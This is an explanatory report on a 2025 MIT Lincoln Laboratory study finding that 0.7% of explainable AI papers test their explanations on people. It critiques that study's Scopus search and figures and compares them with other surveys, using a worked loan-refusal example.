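# The finding that 0.7% of explainable AI papers test their explanations on people, and how to run such a test

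## What the Lincoln Laboratory study reported

Explainable AI (XAI) research develops methods meant to help people understand why an AI system produced an output. If a bank's software refuses a loan, for example, an XAI method gives the applicant or the loan officer an explanation of the refusal. Researchers can check whether people understand such explanations by running a human test, a study in which people see or use the explanations while the researchers record their answers or performance. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database of research papers and found 18,254 on XAI, of which 128 (0.7%) reported a human test.

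Ashley Suh, Isabelle Hurley, Nora Smith and Ho Chit Siu wrote the study at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre in Lexington, Massachusetts, where Smith is a research librarian. They presented it at CHI, the main academic conference on how people use computers, held in Yokohama from 26 April to 1 May 2025. The seven-page paper is Article 276 of the conference's Extended Abstracts, dated 25 April. It appeared as "late-breaking work", a category for short reports of early results, and Suh and colleagues describe it as a "prequel" to a fuller analysis.

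After the conference, MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran a newsroom article about the study. The article gives the number of papers with a human test as 126. The number in the paper is 128 throughout, and both round to 0.7%.

Suh told the newsroom that the team had guessed the figure would be 40%, or perhaps 30% if they were pessimistic: "We had no idea it would be 0.7%." At CHI, researchers from medicine and from privacy and security told the team that their own fields have the same problem. A researcher in disability studies described developers who test tools for blind people on sighted people wearing blindfolds. Suh and colleagues ask XAI researchers to test their explanations on the people meant to use them, and ask reviewers to challenge claims of explainability that come with little or no evidence.

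### What the percentage counts

Suh and colleagues counted papers, not systems in use. The newsroom article's opening statement that "most explainable AI systems lack human validation" could easily lead a reader to think that 99% of the explainable AI now in use has never been tested on people, which the study did not measure. One method can appear in a single paper and then run in thousands of products, while many published methods probably never reach a product. A company can also test its explanations on its own customers without publishing the results. And sometimes one group publishes a method and another group tests it two years later, but the original paper still counts as having no human test.

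A count of systems would have to start from a list of products rather than a search of the research literature. *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study that did this. A team led by MIT Critical Care looked at the more than 1,300 AI-based medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised, and found that only three had been tested for whether they improve patients' health. The study did not examine whether doctors understand the devices' explanations.

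An explanation that nobody has tried on people may still work very well, so it would also be wrong to conclude that 99% of explanations don't work. Before the 2025 paper, Siu had worked on a test of one type of explanation, formal specifications. These are mathematical formulas that set out how an AI system will behave, and researchers can translate them into ordinary sentences. Some researchers had claimed that people can use them to understand what an AI will decide. As MIT News reported, the Lincoln Laboratory team gave participants the specification of an AI agent's plan in a virtual game and asked them to check whether the plan would succeed. The participants were right less than half the time. This result is evidence against formal specifications as explanations, but for nearly all of the 18,254 papers, the search found no evidence from people on whether the explanations work.

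Suh and colleagues counted a paper among the 128 if it tested its explanations on people, even if those explanations confused every participant. The count therefore doesn't measure how many papers had explanations that worked.

### Why black-box models prompted the field

A bank that decides on loans by a written rule can answer a complaint by pointing to the rule, but much of modern AI has no such rule. A neural network learns from past cases by adjusting its internal values, often millions or billions of them, until its outputs fit those cases. The result is a long calculation in which no single value stands for a reason, so an engineer can print every value and still be unable to tell an applicant why the network turned her down.

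Such a model is usually called a black box. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's project page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, gives the standard definition, which is that users can see the inputs and outputs but not the workings in between. Its examples of decisions include diagnosing a disease, forecasting the strength of a storm and matching a job seeker with a well-paid post.

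Accuracy figures only partly help. Even if the bank knows that its network is right about 95% of borrowers, the applicant can't tell whether she is among the other 5%, and the loan officer can't tell whether the network relied on a mistyped income. Suh and colleagues similarly object to describing a model by its "accuracy" and "confidence", since neither captures how people will interpret it in practice. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, both the US standards agency NIST and a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA identified XAI as a crucial part of trustworthy AI.

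### One refused loan, explained five ways

Suh and colleagues list the common approaches as rule-based reasoning, visualisations of what happens inside a deep network, text-based explanations and "example-driven counterfactuals". Other authors divide the field differently. This report uses five categories, illustrated with an invented case: feature attribution, counterfactual, example-based, rules and plain text.

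A woman asks her bank for a $20,000 loan, to be repaid over five years. She earns $48,000 a year, or $4,000 a month, and already pays $1,400 a month on other debts, which is 35% of her income. She has paid a bill late twice in the past two years and has been in her job for eight months. The bank's neural network estimates a 0.71 probability that she will repay the loan. The bank requires a probability of at least 0.80, so it refuses.

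**Feature attribution** scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For her application the scores might look like this:

| Input | Her value | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: average estimate for all applicants | | 0.84 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 35% | −0.09 |
| Late payments in the past two years | 2 | −0.06 |
| Time in current job | 8 months | −0.02 |
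| Yearly income | $48,000 | +0.04 |
| Estimate for her | | 0.71 |

The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the model's average output and its output for her. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, produces scores with this property. In principle, it reveals her details to the model one at a time, measures how far each one moves the expected output, and averages that movement over every possible order. Four details can be revealed in 24 orders. A hundred details have far too many orders to try them all, so in practice the software usually has to approximate or exploit some special structure in the model. For an image, attribution methods typically shade the regions that counted most, so a radiologist would see a coloured patch on the scan.

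The table shows the applicant what hurt her application, but not how much any of it would have to change. A **counterfactual explanation** shows this by describing a change to the input that would have changed the output: "If your monthly debt payments had been $1,000 instead of $1,400, the bank would have approved the loan." To find such a change, a program tries altered versions of her application, looking for a small alteration that raises the estimate to 0.80. Usually more than one would work. For example, a higher income with the same debts might also have been enough. The designer has to decide which version she sees and rule out useless ones, such as one that requires her to be older.

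An **example-based explanation** compares her case with similar past ones: "Of the three past borrowers whose applications most resembled yours, two fell behind on their payments." Different measures of resemblance can pick out different borrowers, and she must work out for herself which of the shared features mattered. A related technique, data attribution, looks for the past cases that most influenced the model during training, which may not be the ones most like hers. *Position* (2026), a paper that used a language model to survey the explainability literature, found data attribution in only 2% of the papers it covered.

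**Rules** state conditions and a result: "Refuse if debt payments exceed 30% of income and the applicant has paid late in the past two years." She meets both conditions. Unlike the explanations above, a rule also covers other applicants. In a 2022 explainer, MIT News calls an explanation of one prediction local and an explanation of a whole model's behaviour global. It says researchers often make a global explanation by building a simpler model that mimics the black box. Deep networks are hard to mimic well, so much of the recent work has gone into local explanations.

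Finally, she might get **plain text**: "We refused the loan because your debts are high for your income and you have recently paid late." A program can fill in such a sentence from the attribution scores. A language model could write the same sentence from her application alone, without access to the calculation that led to the refusal.

Siu told the laboratory's newsroom that researchers often treat natural language or brevity as a sign that an output is explainable, though neither is necessary or sufficient. Plain text still appeals to non-specialists. Northeastern University's *Inside the project to make AI explainable for all* quotes Upol Ehsan, a researcher who worked on an early system that made an AI agent "think aloud" in English. He wants people to be able to challenge an AI system's output, and he says of deep, feature-level explanations that "for most lay users, that's not actionable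 or contestable".

### Explaining a model afterwards, or building a readable one

Every explanation the applicant has received so far is post-hoc, meaning it was produced for a model that is not itself readable. A separate procedure described the network's decision after it was made, and that description can be wrong. Suppose the two-condition rule above gives the same answer as the network on 92 of every 100 applications. The rule gets the network's decision wrong on the other eight, and even where the answers agree, the network may have computed its answer differently. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes.

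The bank could avoid this problem by using a model that is interpretable by design, meaning one whose rules or structure people are meant to be able to read. In a simple points scorecard, for example, every applicant starts with 100 points. Applicants lose 25 if debt payments exceed 30% of their income, 10 for each late payment in the past two years, and 5 if they have been in their job for less than a year. The bank lends to those with 70 points or more. Our applicant loses 50 points, ends on 50, and can do the sum herself. The explanation cannot be unfaithful to the decision because it doesn't come from a second model.

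*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) adopts a definition of XAI as methods to "produce or complement" AI models so that people can understand their logic and results. This covers both building understandable models and adding explanations to existing ones. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose 2019 article argued for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, uses a separate word for each. According to Suh and colleagues, she uses "explainable" for the post-hoc treatment of a black box and "interpretable" for a model whose design draws on expert understanding of the subject. Most of the field uses the two words interchangeably.

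In some of the papers that Suh and colleagues read closely, researchers used the second route as a reason to skip the human test, claiming that their work was explainable by design. A few had built their models with experts in the subject, which would satisfy Rudin's definition, but had not formally tested the result on those experts or anyone else. Suh and colleagues reject this exemption, citing earlier work in which experts were vastly overconfident about their understanding of methods they had helped to create. Even with a scorecard, whose arithmetic is visible, the bank would still not know whether applicants can work out from it what to change, or whether a loan officer would notice a late payment entered twice. Without a human test, a scorecard paper is excluded from the 0.7%, just as a neural network paper would be.

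## How the 0.7% was counted

The 0.7% is 128 papers out of 18,254. A keyword search returned the 18,254. To find the 128, Suh and colleagues ran a narrower search, which returned 253 papers. They read only those 253, not the other 18,001, to see which had tested their explanations on people.

### The search

Designing the search took three months. The team and Smith, the librarian, tried a set of keywords, checked the results, added or removed terms and tried again. They wanted a single search that other researchers could repeat and update. This is harder than an ordinary search because, as Smith told MIT Lincoln Laboratory's newsroom, "you get one hit, so it needs to be a good one." In an ordinary search, a researcher can keep trying new words until the right papers turn up.

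They ran the search in Scopus, a database of research papers owned by the publisher Elsevier. Scopus covers many fields and includes preprints, which are papers researchers post online before peer review. Much AI research appears first as a preprint because the field moves faster than journals.

The query combines four lists of terms. The names in the left-hand column are shorthand for the lists and do not appear in the query.

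| Shorthand | Terms in the query |
|---|---|
| EXPLAIN | `explainab* OR understandab* OR interpretab* OR transparen*` |
| MACHINE | `"artificial intelligence" OR "AI" OR "machine learning" OR "ML"` |
| PERSON | `human OR "human-subject" OR user OR "end-user"` |
| TESTING | `experiment* OR test OR trial OR evaluat* OR validat* OR feedback OR interview` |

The search for all XAI papers was:

```
TITLE-ABS(((EXPLAIN) W/1 (MACHINE)) OR XAI)
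AND LANGUAGE(english)
AND NOT (TITLE(review OR survey OR overview) OR DOCTYPE(cr OR re))
```

Elsevier's help page *How can I best use the Advanced search?* explains the codes. `TITLE-ABS` searches only titles and abstracts. `DOCTYPE` selects by document type, where `re` is a review and `cr` is a conference review, an entry that describes a whole volume of conference papers. The asterisk stands for any ending, so `explainab*` finds both "explainable" and "explainability". `W/1` means that two terms are within one word of each other. They can come in either order, according to the University of Oulu library's guide, so "explainable AI" and "AI explainability" both match.

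The search finds every paper with a term like "explainable" beside a term like "AI" in its title or abstract, or with the abbreviation "XAI". It keeps only papers in English and excludes reviews.

The narrower search adds one line, directly after the first:

```
AND TITLE-ABS((PERSON) PRE/1 (TESTING))
```

`PRE/1` also means within one word, but the word for a person has to come first. "Human evaluation" and "user feedback" match, while "feedback from users" does not. According to another Elsevier help page, *Search Tips*, Scopus finds plurals automatically but not other endings, so "user test" and "user tests" match and "user testing" does not. "User study", a common name for a human test, does not match either, although a paper that uses it can still match on another phrase in its abstract.

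Suh and colleagues say they left out review articles, workshop papers and papers not in English. The query filters out reviews and non-English papers, but it has no term that would remove workshop papers, and Elsevier's list of document types has no code for them. Either the team removed them in a step the paper does not describe, or some are still among the 18,254.

Anyone with access to Scopus can run both searches, with a couple of adjustments. Suh and colleagues printed `interpretab*` inside quotation marks. Elsevier, which made Scopus stricter about search syntax in the summer of 2025, now advises against putting quotation marks around a single word, especially one with an asterisk. Elsevier also planned to finish changing the order in which Scopus applies AND, OR and AND NOT by early 2026. Feldner (2025) explains in a Scopus blog post, *Boolean searches in Scopus*, that the new order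 applies only where brackets don't already determine the order. This query gives the same result under both the old and new orders.

Repeating the search will still return more than 18,254 papers, because the query has no date limit and Scopus keeps growing. Adding `AND PUBYEAR BEF 2025` removes papers from 2025 onwards and should bring the total closer to the original. An exact match is unlikely because Suh and colleagues do not say when they searched.

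### From 18,254 papers to 128

| Stage | Papers | Share of all XAI papers |
|---|---|---|
| XAI term in title or abstract | 18,254 | 100% |
| Also has a phrase such as "user feedback" | 253 | 1.39% |
| On topic | 237 | 1.30% |
| Reports a human test | 128 | 0.70% |

About a quarter of the 18,254 are preprints. Scopus stores a preprint and its published version as separate, unlinked records, as Elsevier explains in *What are preprints?*, so the same research can count twice.

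Suh and colleagues call the 253 papers "claims about humans". The label is a little misleading, because these papers only share the use of a listed phrase in the title or abstract. A researcher can write "user feedback" without claiming that anyone will understand the explanations. If a researcher claims that a method makes AI understandable to everyone but uses none of the listed phrases, the paper stays among the 18,001 that nobody read for the count.

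The team set aside 16 of the 253 papers as off topic because they did not present an XAI method. These were reviews of the field that the filter had missed, philosophical arguments about explainability, and summaries of several papers by particular graduate students. That left 237, of which 128 reported a human test and 109 did not.

Two percentages come out of these numbers:

128 ÷ 18,254 = 0.0070, or 0.7%

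128 ÷ 237 = 0.54, or 54%

The 54% is a share of only the papers that somebody read, while the 0.7% is a share of all the papers in the search and counts every unread one as having no human test. If some of the unread papers did report a human test, the true share is higher, so 0.7% is best understood as a minimum.

The choice between the two matters because Suh and colleagues set out to find how many of the XAI papers that claim human explainability back the claim with evidence. If the 253 papers are the ones with "claims about humans", as labeled, the answer is 54% once the off-topic papers are removed. The answer is 0.7% only if all 18,254 papers make such a claim. Many surely do, since "explainable" suggests that somebody will understand the explanation. But the team did not check this paper by paper, and they accept that some XAI research has other aims, such as using explanations to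 make scientific discoveries.

The team removed off-topic papers from the 253 but not from the 18,254, which must contain some too. They found that this hardly changes the result. If the same fraction of the larger set is off topic, about 17,100 papers remain, and the 128 are 0.75% of them instead of 0.7%.

### How the raters scored each paper

Three people with a background in XAI scored each paper. A paper got a 1 if its authors had run any experiment with people to test the XAI method they proposed, and a 0 if not. The raters took this rule from a small survey by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*. The experiment had to be in the paper itself, so citing somebody else's did not count. When the raters disagreed, they settled the score together. They do not report how often they disagreed, which would have helped readers judge how clear the rule was.

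Suh and colleagues list four common reasons for a 0 but don't say how many of the 109 papers each one accounts for. One is the claim, discussed above, that the work is explainable by design. Another is that the paper offered a framework for explanations, or a method for evaluating them, without testing it on anyone.

The remaining two are less obvious, because people did take part in the research. In some papers, people supplied training data. For instance, a bank could ask its loan officers to write out reasons for several thousand past refusals, then train a model to produce similar text. This would not show whether applicants can understand what the model writes.

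In other papers, researchers compared explanations with answers that people had supplied. Suppose radiologists outline the tumour on each of 500 scans, a feature attribution method colours a patch on each scan, and a program calculates how much of the outlined area the patch covers. A high overlap shows that the patch falls where a radiologist would look, but not that it helps a radiologist read the scan, because no radiologist in this study saw the patch.

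Nearly all the papers without a human test reported how well their algorithm performed, and some added a few sample explanations. Suh and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence. They compare an explanation to a signal, whose sender cannot know it worked until someone confirms receiving and understanding it. On that view, a good overlap score describes only the sending end. The comparison is fair for any paper whose authors say that people will understand their explanations. It is weaker when the authors claim only that an explanation is faithful, since they can check that by computer.

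Researchers who knew of the call for human tests did not run them noticeably more often. Of the 253 papers, 11 cited Miller and colleagues, who had argued for such tests, and six of those 11 reported one, about the same rate as among all 253. Eleven papers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### What the 128 human tests were like

A score of 1 means only that some kind of human test took place. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not give the number of participants, and three gave only an approximate number. Many also left out the participants' expertise, education and workplace, and whether the participants knew the authors. A colleague from the same laboratory may have reasons to call a method good that a stranger would not have.

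Many of the tests used college students, including tests of explanations meant for pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts. Students lack the knowledge the target users have. A doctor might see that an explanation relies on an irrelevant detail in a patient's record, while a student would find the same explanation clear.

Some researchers did find experts, but only two or three. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that experts are hard to recruit, especially ones who haven't helped build the tool. Still, a group that small supports few conclusions. If two out of three experts approve of an explanation and one of those two changes their mind, approval falls from 67% to 33%.

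The questions were often weak as well. Many papers relied on something close to "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" The woman whose bank refused her a loan could say yes because the explanation was short and well written, and still not know whether to pay off debts or wait until she had been in her job longer. Other researchers asked participants to choose between the new explanation and a plainly worse one, with grammatical errors or faulty logic. Participants may have chosen the new explanation only because they noticed the errors in the other one.

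Suh and colleagues describe most of these weaknesses with words such as "many" rather than counts, so the number of sound tests among the 128 can't be worked out. They say the scoring may need to change, because a paper can include an evaluation without including a good one. A stricter rule would lower the percentage, to 0.35% if it excluded half of the tests, for example.

### Errors in the published figures

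Several of the published numbers are inconsistent. Suh and colleagues say in their results that 54% of the 237 papers had a human test, but give 56% in their discussion. Dividing the counts gives 54%, and no pair of numbers in the table of stages gives 56%.

They also report that the 18,254 papers consist of 13,839 published papers and 4,394 preprints, but those add up to 18,233, which is 21 short. The difference doesn't change the result, because 128 is 0.70% of either total. The figure of 126 in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's newsroom article also rounds to 0.7% of either total.

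A table in the paper describes the percentages as shares of all XAI papers "over the last decade", but the printed query has no date limit. This probably makes little difference, because most XAI research is recent. Suh and colleagues also write that none of the 23 papers in the 2017 survey included empirical testing, but Miller and colleagues gave four of the 17 papers they judged on topic a score of 1 for human testing.

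The newsroom article says the team "reviewed more than 18,000 papers", which is more likely to mislead because the team searched that many but read 253. A reader who takes "reviewed" to mean "read" will think the researchers read 18,254 papers and found human tests in almost none, which would be much stronger evidence than the study provides.

The paper itself contains a similar mistake. Suh and colleagues say that, of the XAI papers that make no explicit mention of humans, fewer than 8 in every 1,000 back their claims with a human test. Their data do not support this. The figure seems to come from dividing 128 by 18,254, which gives 7 in every 1,000, but that is the rate for all the papers together. All 128 human tests came from the 253 papers that mentioned humans in one of the listed phrases. The team did not open any of the papers without such a phrase, so they found no human tests among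 them.

The newsroom article further distorts the claim by turning the rate into a count. It refers to "approximately 1,000 papers that never mention humans at all", of which fewer than a dozen had any validation. The study has no such group of 1,000. It found no listed phrase in 18,001 papers, and some of those may well mention humans in other words or describe a human test in the main text, which was not searched.

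The rate among those 18,001 papers could be close to zero or much higher than 8 in 1,000, and the overall percentage depends heavily on it. If 5% of them reported a human test, that would add 900 papers to the 128 and raise the overall share from 0.7% to 5.6%. To estimate the rate, somebody would have to read a random sample of the unread papers.

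## Checking whether 0.7% is right

Other teams have counted how often XAI papers report a human test and found shares from 11% to 32%. Each team looked at a different set of papers, so none of these figures can replace the 0.7%. But the gap is too wide to be chance, and much of it probably comes from Suh and colleagues' search.

### Human tests that the search missed

The narrower search leaves out the terms "user study", "survey", "participant", "expert" and "clinician". If a researcher wrote "participants who saw the explanations made fewer mistakes", the search would miss her paper.

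The team kept the list short because, as Smith told MIT Lincoln Laboratory's newsroom, the challenge was to capture the right papers "without too many irrelevant hits". The search did well at limiting irrelevant hits, since about half of the 253 papers it returned reported a human test.

For *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2023) searched more broadly. In July 2022, they searched Scopus and two other databases for papers that combined an XAI term with a term such as "user study" or "user survey". This gave them 1,988 papers after they removed duplicates, but about nine in ten did not meet their criteria. They added 14 papers found through citations to the rest, for a total of 220 papers in which researchers had asked people about AI explanations.

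Peters and Carman found 92 more papers than Suh and colleagues did, even though they stopped searching almost three years before the Suh paper came out. They also left out studies with five or fewer participants, which Suh and colleagues would have counted. Peters and Carman's yearly count was rising fast, from 46 papers in 2020 to 84 in 2021.

The two totals measure slightly different things. Peters and Carman included any study of how people perceive explanations, even if the researchers were testing somebody else's method, and some of their papers may not be in Scopus. But other collections also suggest that 0.7% is too low. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, searched with terms including "user study" and "participant" and analysed 97 papers with human tests from just five years. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot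 Advance Without Better User Studies*, gathered 607 XAI papers with user studies. Even if only half of those 607 are among the 18,254, the share is 1.7%.

A better list of words would still miss some tests, because the search covers only titles and abstracts. A researcher with a new attribution method may devote the whole abstract to the method and mention the human test only in the body of the paper. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), screeners read 8,226 titles and abstracts, looking for user studies of real XAI systems. They ruled out 6,880 papers on that basis but had to open the other 1,346, because the abstract either looked promising or left them in doubt.

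### Papers with no method to test

The 0.7% also depends on the total of 18,254 papers, many of which may not belong there. Suppose a team trains a network to find tumours, runs SHAP on it and writes "explainable AI" in the abstract. The search would count this as an XAI paper, but the raters gave a 1 only to researchers who had tested the XAI method they proposed, and this team proposed none.

Such papers are common in medicine. Charles Darwin University's *First "hype cycle" of AI development put tech above humans* (2026) describes a review of XAI in biomedical sensing and imaging, in which 77% of the studies used SHAP. One of the reviewers, Niusha Shafiabady, said that very few studies had checked whether clinicians could interpret the SHAP explanations correctly. It's fair to criticise a team for skipping this check if they tell doctors that the output is understandable, but less fair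 to count them among researchers who invented an explanation method and never tried it on anyone.

A survey of AI conference papers allows a rough correction. For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) searched the titles of papers at 12 major conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". Of the 606 papers they found, only 312 (51%) introduced an XAI method. The rest were 112 companion pieces such as tutorials and workshop papers, 133 papers that were not about explaining a machine learning model, and 49 that applied or evaluated existing methods.

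If the same 51% of the 18,254 papers introduced a method, about 9,400 would remain, and the 128 would be 1.4% of them. The correction could well be larger, because AI conferences favour new methods, while Scopus also covers medical and engineering journals, whose authors more often apply existing ones. Suh and colleagues' correction for off-topic papers was much smaller, at 6%, because they estimated it from the 253 papers with a phrase like "user feedback". Those papers are more likely than the rest to be about explaining something to people.

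### Weak tests

The errors described so far make the figure too low, but the scoring rule accepts even the weakest human test, so the figure looks better than it should. Suh and colleagues don't report how many of the 128 papers tested the explanations on target users.

Nauta and colleagues did record something close to this. Of the 312 papers that introduced a method, 22% had a user study, and 23% of those studies took place in a real application with domain experts such as doctors. That is about 16 papers, or 5%. If the same 23% applied to Suh and colleagues' 128, about 29 papers would be left, or 0.16% of the total. Counting only such studies is too strict for some explanations, such as those meant for loan applicants, which should be tested on people like them rather than on domain experts. But the percentage depends heavily on what counts as a test.

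### The authors' reply

Suh and colleagues anticipated the complaint about their search. They reply that even if 0.7% were too low by a factor of ten, only 7% of XAI papers would have tested their explanations on people.

The arithmetic is right. Even if the search undercounted papers with a human test by a factor of 30, the share would be 21%, and most XAI papers would still lack one. But a much smaller error would make the paper's title, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, false. Another 55 papers with a human test would push the share above 1%, and that is only one in every 327 of the papers nobody read.

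There is also no reason to think the error is at most a factor of ten. In their introduction, Suh and colleagues cite Nauta and colleagues' finding that one in five papers had a user study, which is about 30 times the rate Suh and colleagues found. Sample size can't explain the difference, although Suh and colleagues present their study as a much larger version of such surveys. If the true rate were 0.7%, a random sample of 312 papers would contain about two with a human test, but Nauta and colleagues found about 69.

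### What other teams counted

The oldest comparison survey is by Miller and colleagues. Four of its on-topic papers had a human test, ten had none, and three were reviews or position papers with no method to test. Leaving out those three, the share with a human test is 4 of 14, or 29%. Suh and colleagues wrongly cite the survey as finding no human tests in 23 papers.

An appendix gives each paper's score. One of the four is the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, a popular attribution method, and Miller and colleagues praise it for its series of experiments with people. The mistake may come from a sentence below the table of results, where they write that "serious human behavioural experiments are not currently being undertaken". A reader who skipped the table could easily take that to mean that none of the papers included such experiments.

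Suh and colleagues also wrongly describe the 23 papers as published at a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. People had sent in the papers for a reading list on the workshop's website, and one dates from 1991. Miller and colleagues called their survey a "light scan" and did not claim that it covered the field. The 29% share is based on 14 papers, so one more paper with a human test would raise it to 36%.

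Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 25 papers on explaining agents that learn by trial and error, most of them tested in video games. They report that 17 had no user testing, which leaves 8, or 32%, that did. They discuss nine papers with participants, though, so the count may be off by one. The tests ranged from three experts to 191 people recruited online, and three papers include few details about the participants.

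Nauta and colleagues' 22% is the most useful of these figures for judging papers that propose a method. They read 312 such papers, drawn from the same conferences throughout. They did not read appendices, so they would have missed any user study reported only there. The share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20% from 2016 to 2020, while the number of XAI papers grew and evaluation by computer became somewhat more common. A third of the papers evaluated their explanations only by showing examples that looked reasonable.

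The newest count is in *Position*, a 2026 survey by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues. They used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. One question was whether the paper's authors claimed to have run a user study with real people. The answer was yes for 11% of the papers, and this varied little between conferences.

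To check the model, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). This is weak evidence for the 11% figure, because the 25 checks were spread over all 20 questions in the survey and probably only one or two concerned user studies. A model that wrongly counted 5% of the papers without a user study as having one would add about 27 false positives to a total of about 66.

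The same method gave 19% at CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference, and 20% at ACL 2025, a language processing conference. Moshkovitz and colleagues say they analysed 79 CVPR papers and 108 ACL papers, but the more precise percentages they published fit 5 out of 26 and 11 out of 56. If the smaller numbers are right, the true CVPR share could be anywhere from about 9% to 38% because of sampling error alone.

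| Count | Papers | Published | How the team found human tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 from a reading list | 1991–2017 | Read each paper | 29% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 on agents that learn by trial and error | 2017–2019 | Read each paper | 32% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduce a method, from 12 AI conferences | 2014–2020 | Read each paper, without appendices | 22% |
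| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three machine learning conferences | 2023–2025 | Language model read each paper | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with an XAI term in title or abstract | No date limit | Read the 253 with a listed phrase | 0.7% |

Some papers cite a figure of 5%, which doesn't belong in the table because it includes evaluation by computer. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* gives it as the share of 381 XAI papers that focused on evaluation. Nauta and colleagues, probably citing the same survey, give it as the share of papers that evaluated their method and quantified the result.

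Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used post-hoc explanations. Only four (11.8%) had run a user study to check that the explanations were correct. Fifteen (44.1%) had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, and eight (23.5%) had not checked at all, five of them because the explanations matched their expectations. When asked about difficulties, 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

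Unlike a count of papers, a survey like this can find unpublished tests on people. But about 70% of the respondents were academics, so it is weak evidence about companies. Another nine people had used only models that are interpretable by design, and three of them had run a user study. That is a higher rate than among the 34, but nine people are too few to show that those who build interpretable models test more.

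### Why the shares differ

The most important difference is how each team looked for human tests. In every survey except Suh and colleagues', a person or a language model read each paper the team counted.

The teams also chose different papers. Nauta and colleagues kept only those that introduced a method, while Suh and colleagues kept any that mentioned explainable AI. Papers at leading conferences have faced tough competition, and their authors may have more money for experiments than most authors in Scopus. On the other hand, none of the surveys focused on conferences about how people use computers, such as CHI, where Moshkovitz and colleagues say user studies are more common.

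The table's figures of 22% and 11% don't establish a decline, because they come from different sets of conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues' three main conferences are just three of the 12 that Nauta and colleagues covered. At CVPR and ACL, which were also among the 12, the recent figures are still about 20%. The subject matter has shifted too. Almost a fifth of the 617 papers were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network. These papers are often written for other researchers, so many of their authors would see no need to test on users.

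Papers that apply XAI sometimes include human tests too. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging Faces Validation Gap*, an article on the trade site HealthManagement.org, describes a review of 371 publications that used XAI on cancer images. Experts or users checked the explanations in 104 of them (28%). Many of these checks were plausibility checks, in which a doctor judges whether the explanation looks right, and some might not meet even Suh and colleagues' lenient rule.

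A rough guess from these surveys is that 6% to 11% of the 18,254 papers report a human test. If 51% of them introduce a method, as in Nauta and colleagues' search, and 11% to 22% of those report a human test, the total is about 1,000 to 2,100 papers. Leaving out human tests in all the other papers makes this guess too low, while assuming that ordinary papers match those at leading conferences may make it too high.

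### Reading a random sample

A random sample would replace the guess with a measurement. Anyone with access to Scopus can list the unread papers by running the main search and changing the extra line of the narrower search from `AND` to `AND NOT`:

```
AND NOT TITLE-ABS((PERSON) PRE/1 (TESTING))
```

The researcher then numbers the results, draws some at random and opens the full text of each, including any appendix. For every paper, she records whether it proposes an XAI method and whether it reports a human test. A second person should score some of the same papers independently, to show whether the rule is clear. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, four screeners did this until their agreement, corrected for chance, was above 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and then one of them continued screening alone.

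Suppose she reads 300 papers and finds no human test in any of them. This would not prove that the other 17,701 have none. If a share *p* of the unread papers has a human test, the probability of drawing 300 without one is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 300 times. The largest share that is still reasonably compatible with her result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

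*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, or 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of papers read quickly gives the same answer. One percent of 18,001 papers is 180. Added to the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, that would make 308 papers, or 1.7% of the total. So even if she found no human tests in her sample, it would be too small to confirm that fewer than 1% of XAI papers have one. To confirm that, she would have to read about 990 papers and find none.

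If human tests are as common as the other surveys suggest, a much smaller effort would be enough to show it. Suppose she reads 400 unread papers and 40 of them report a human test. Her estimate is 10%, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval around it:

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) = 0.10 ± 0.03

The interval runs from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 1,300 to 2,300 of the 18,001 papers, which is 10 to 18 times the 128. If many researchers each drew their own sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. At ten minutes a paper, one person could read 400 papers in about 67 hours, far less than the three months the team spent designing the search.

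She could get a more precise estimate from the same hours of reading by dividing the unread papers into two groups before drawing her sample. The first group would hold papers with a term such as "participants" or "user study" in the abstract, and the second would hold the rest. Most of the missing human tests are probably in the first group, which is smaller, so she would read a larger fraction of it. She would then estimate the number of tests in each group and add the two estimates.

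As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a sample, a criticism of the count, or the fuller analysis that Suh and colleagues promised. They wanted to refine the search, separate different kinds of XAI research, and find out how many tests used experts and how many used students. They also planned to score the wider set of papers on whether each drew on the social sciences. To do that, they would have to open many of the papers they left unread, and they could record any human tests at the same time.

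## Deciding whether an explanation needs a human test

A researcher who calls a method explainable may mean only that its explanations match the model, which a computer can largely check. If she means that people will understand more or act differently because of them, somebody has to try the explanations on people. The bank that refused the $20,000 loan could make any of these claims:

| Claim | In the loan example | Who has to take part in a test |
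|---|---|---|
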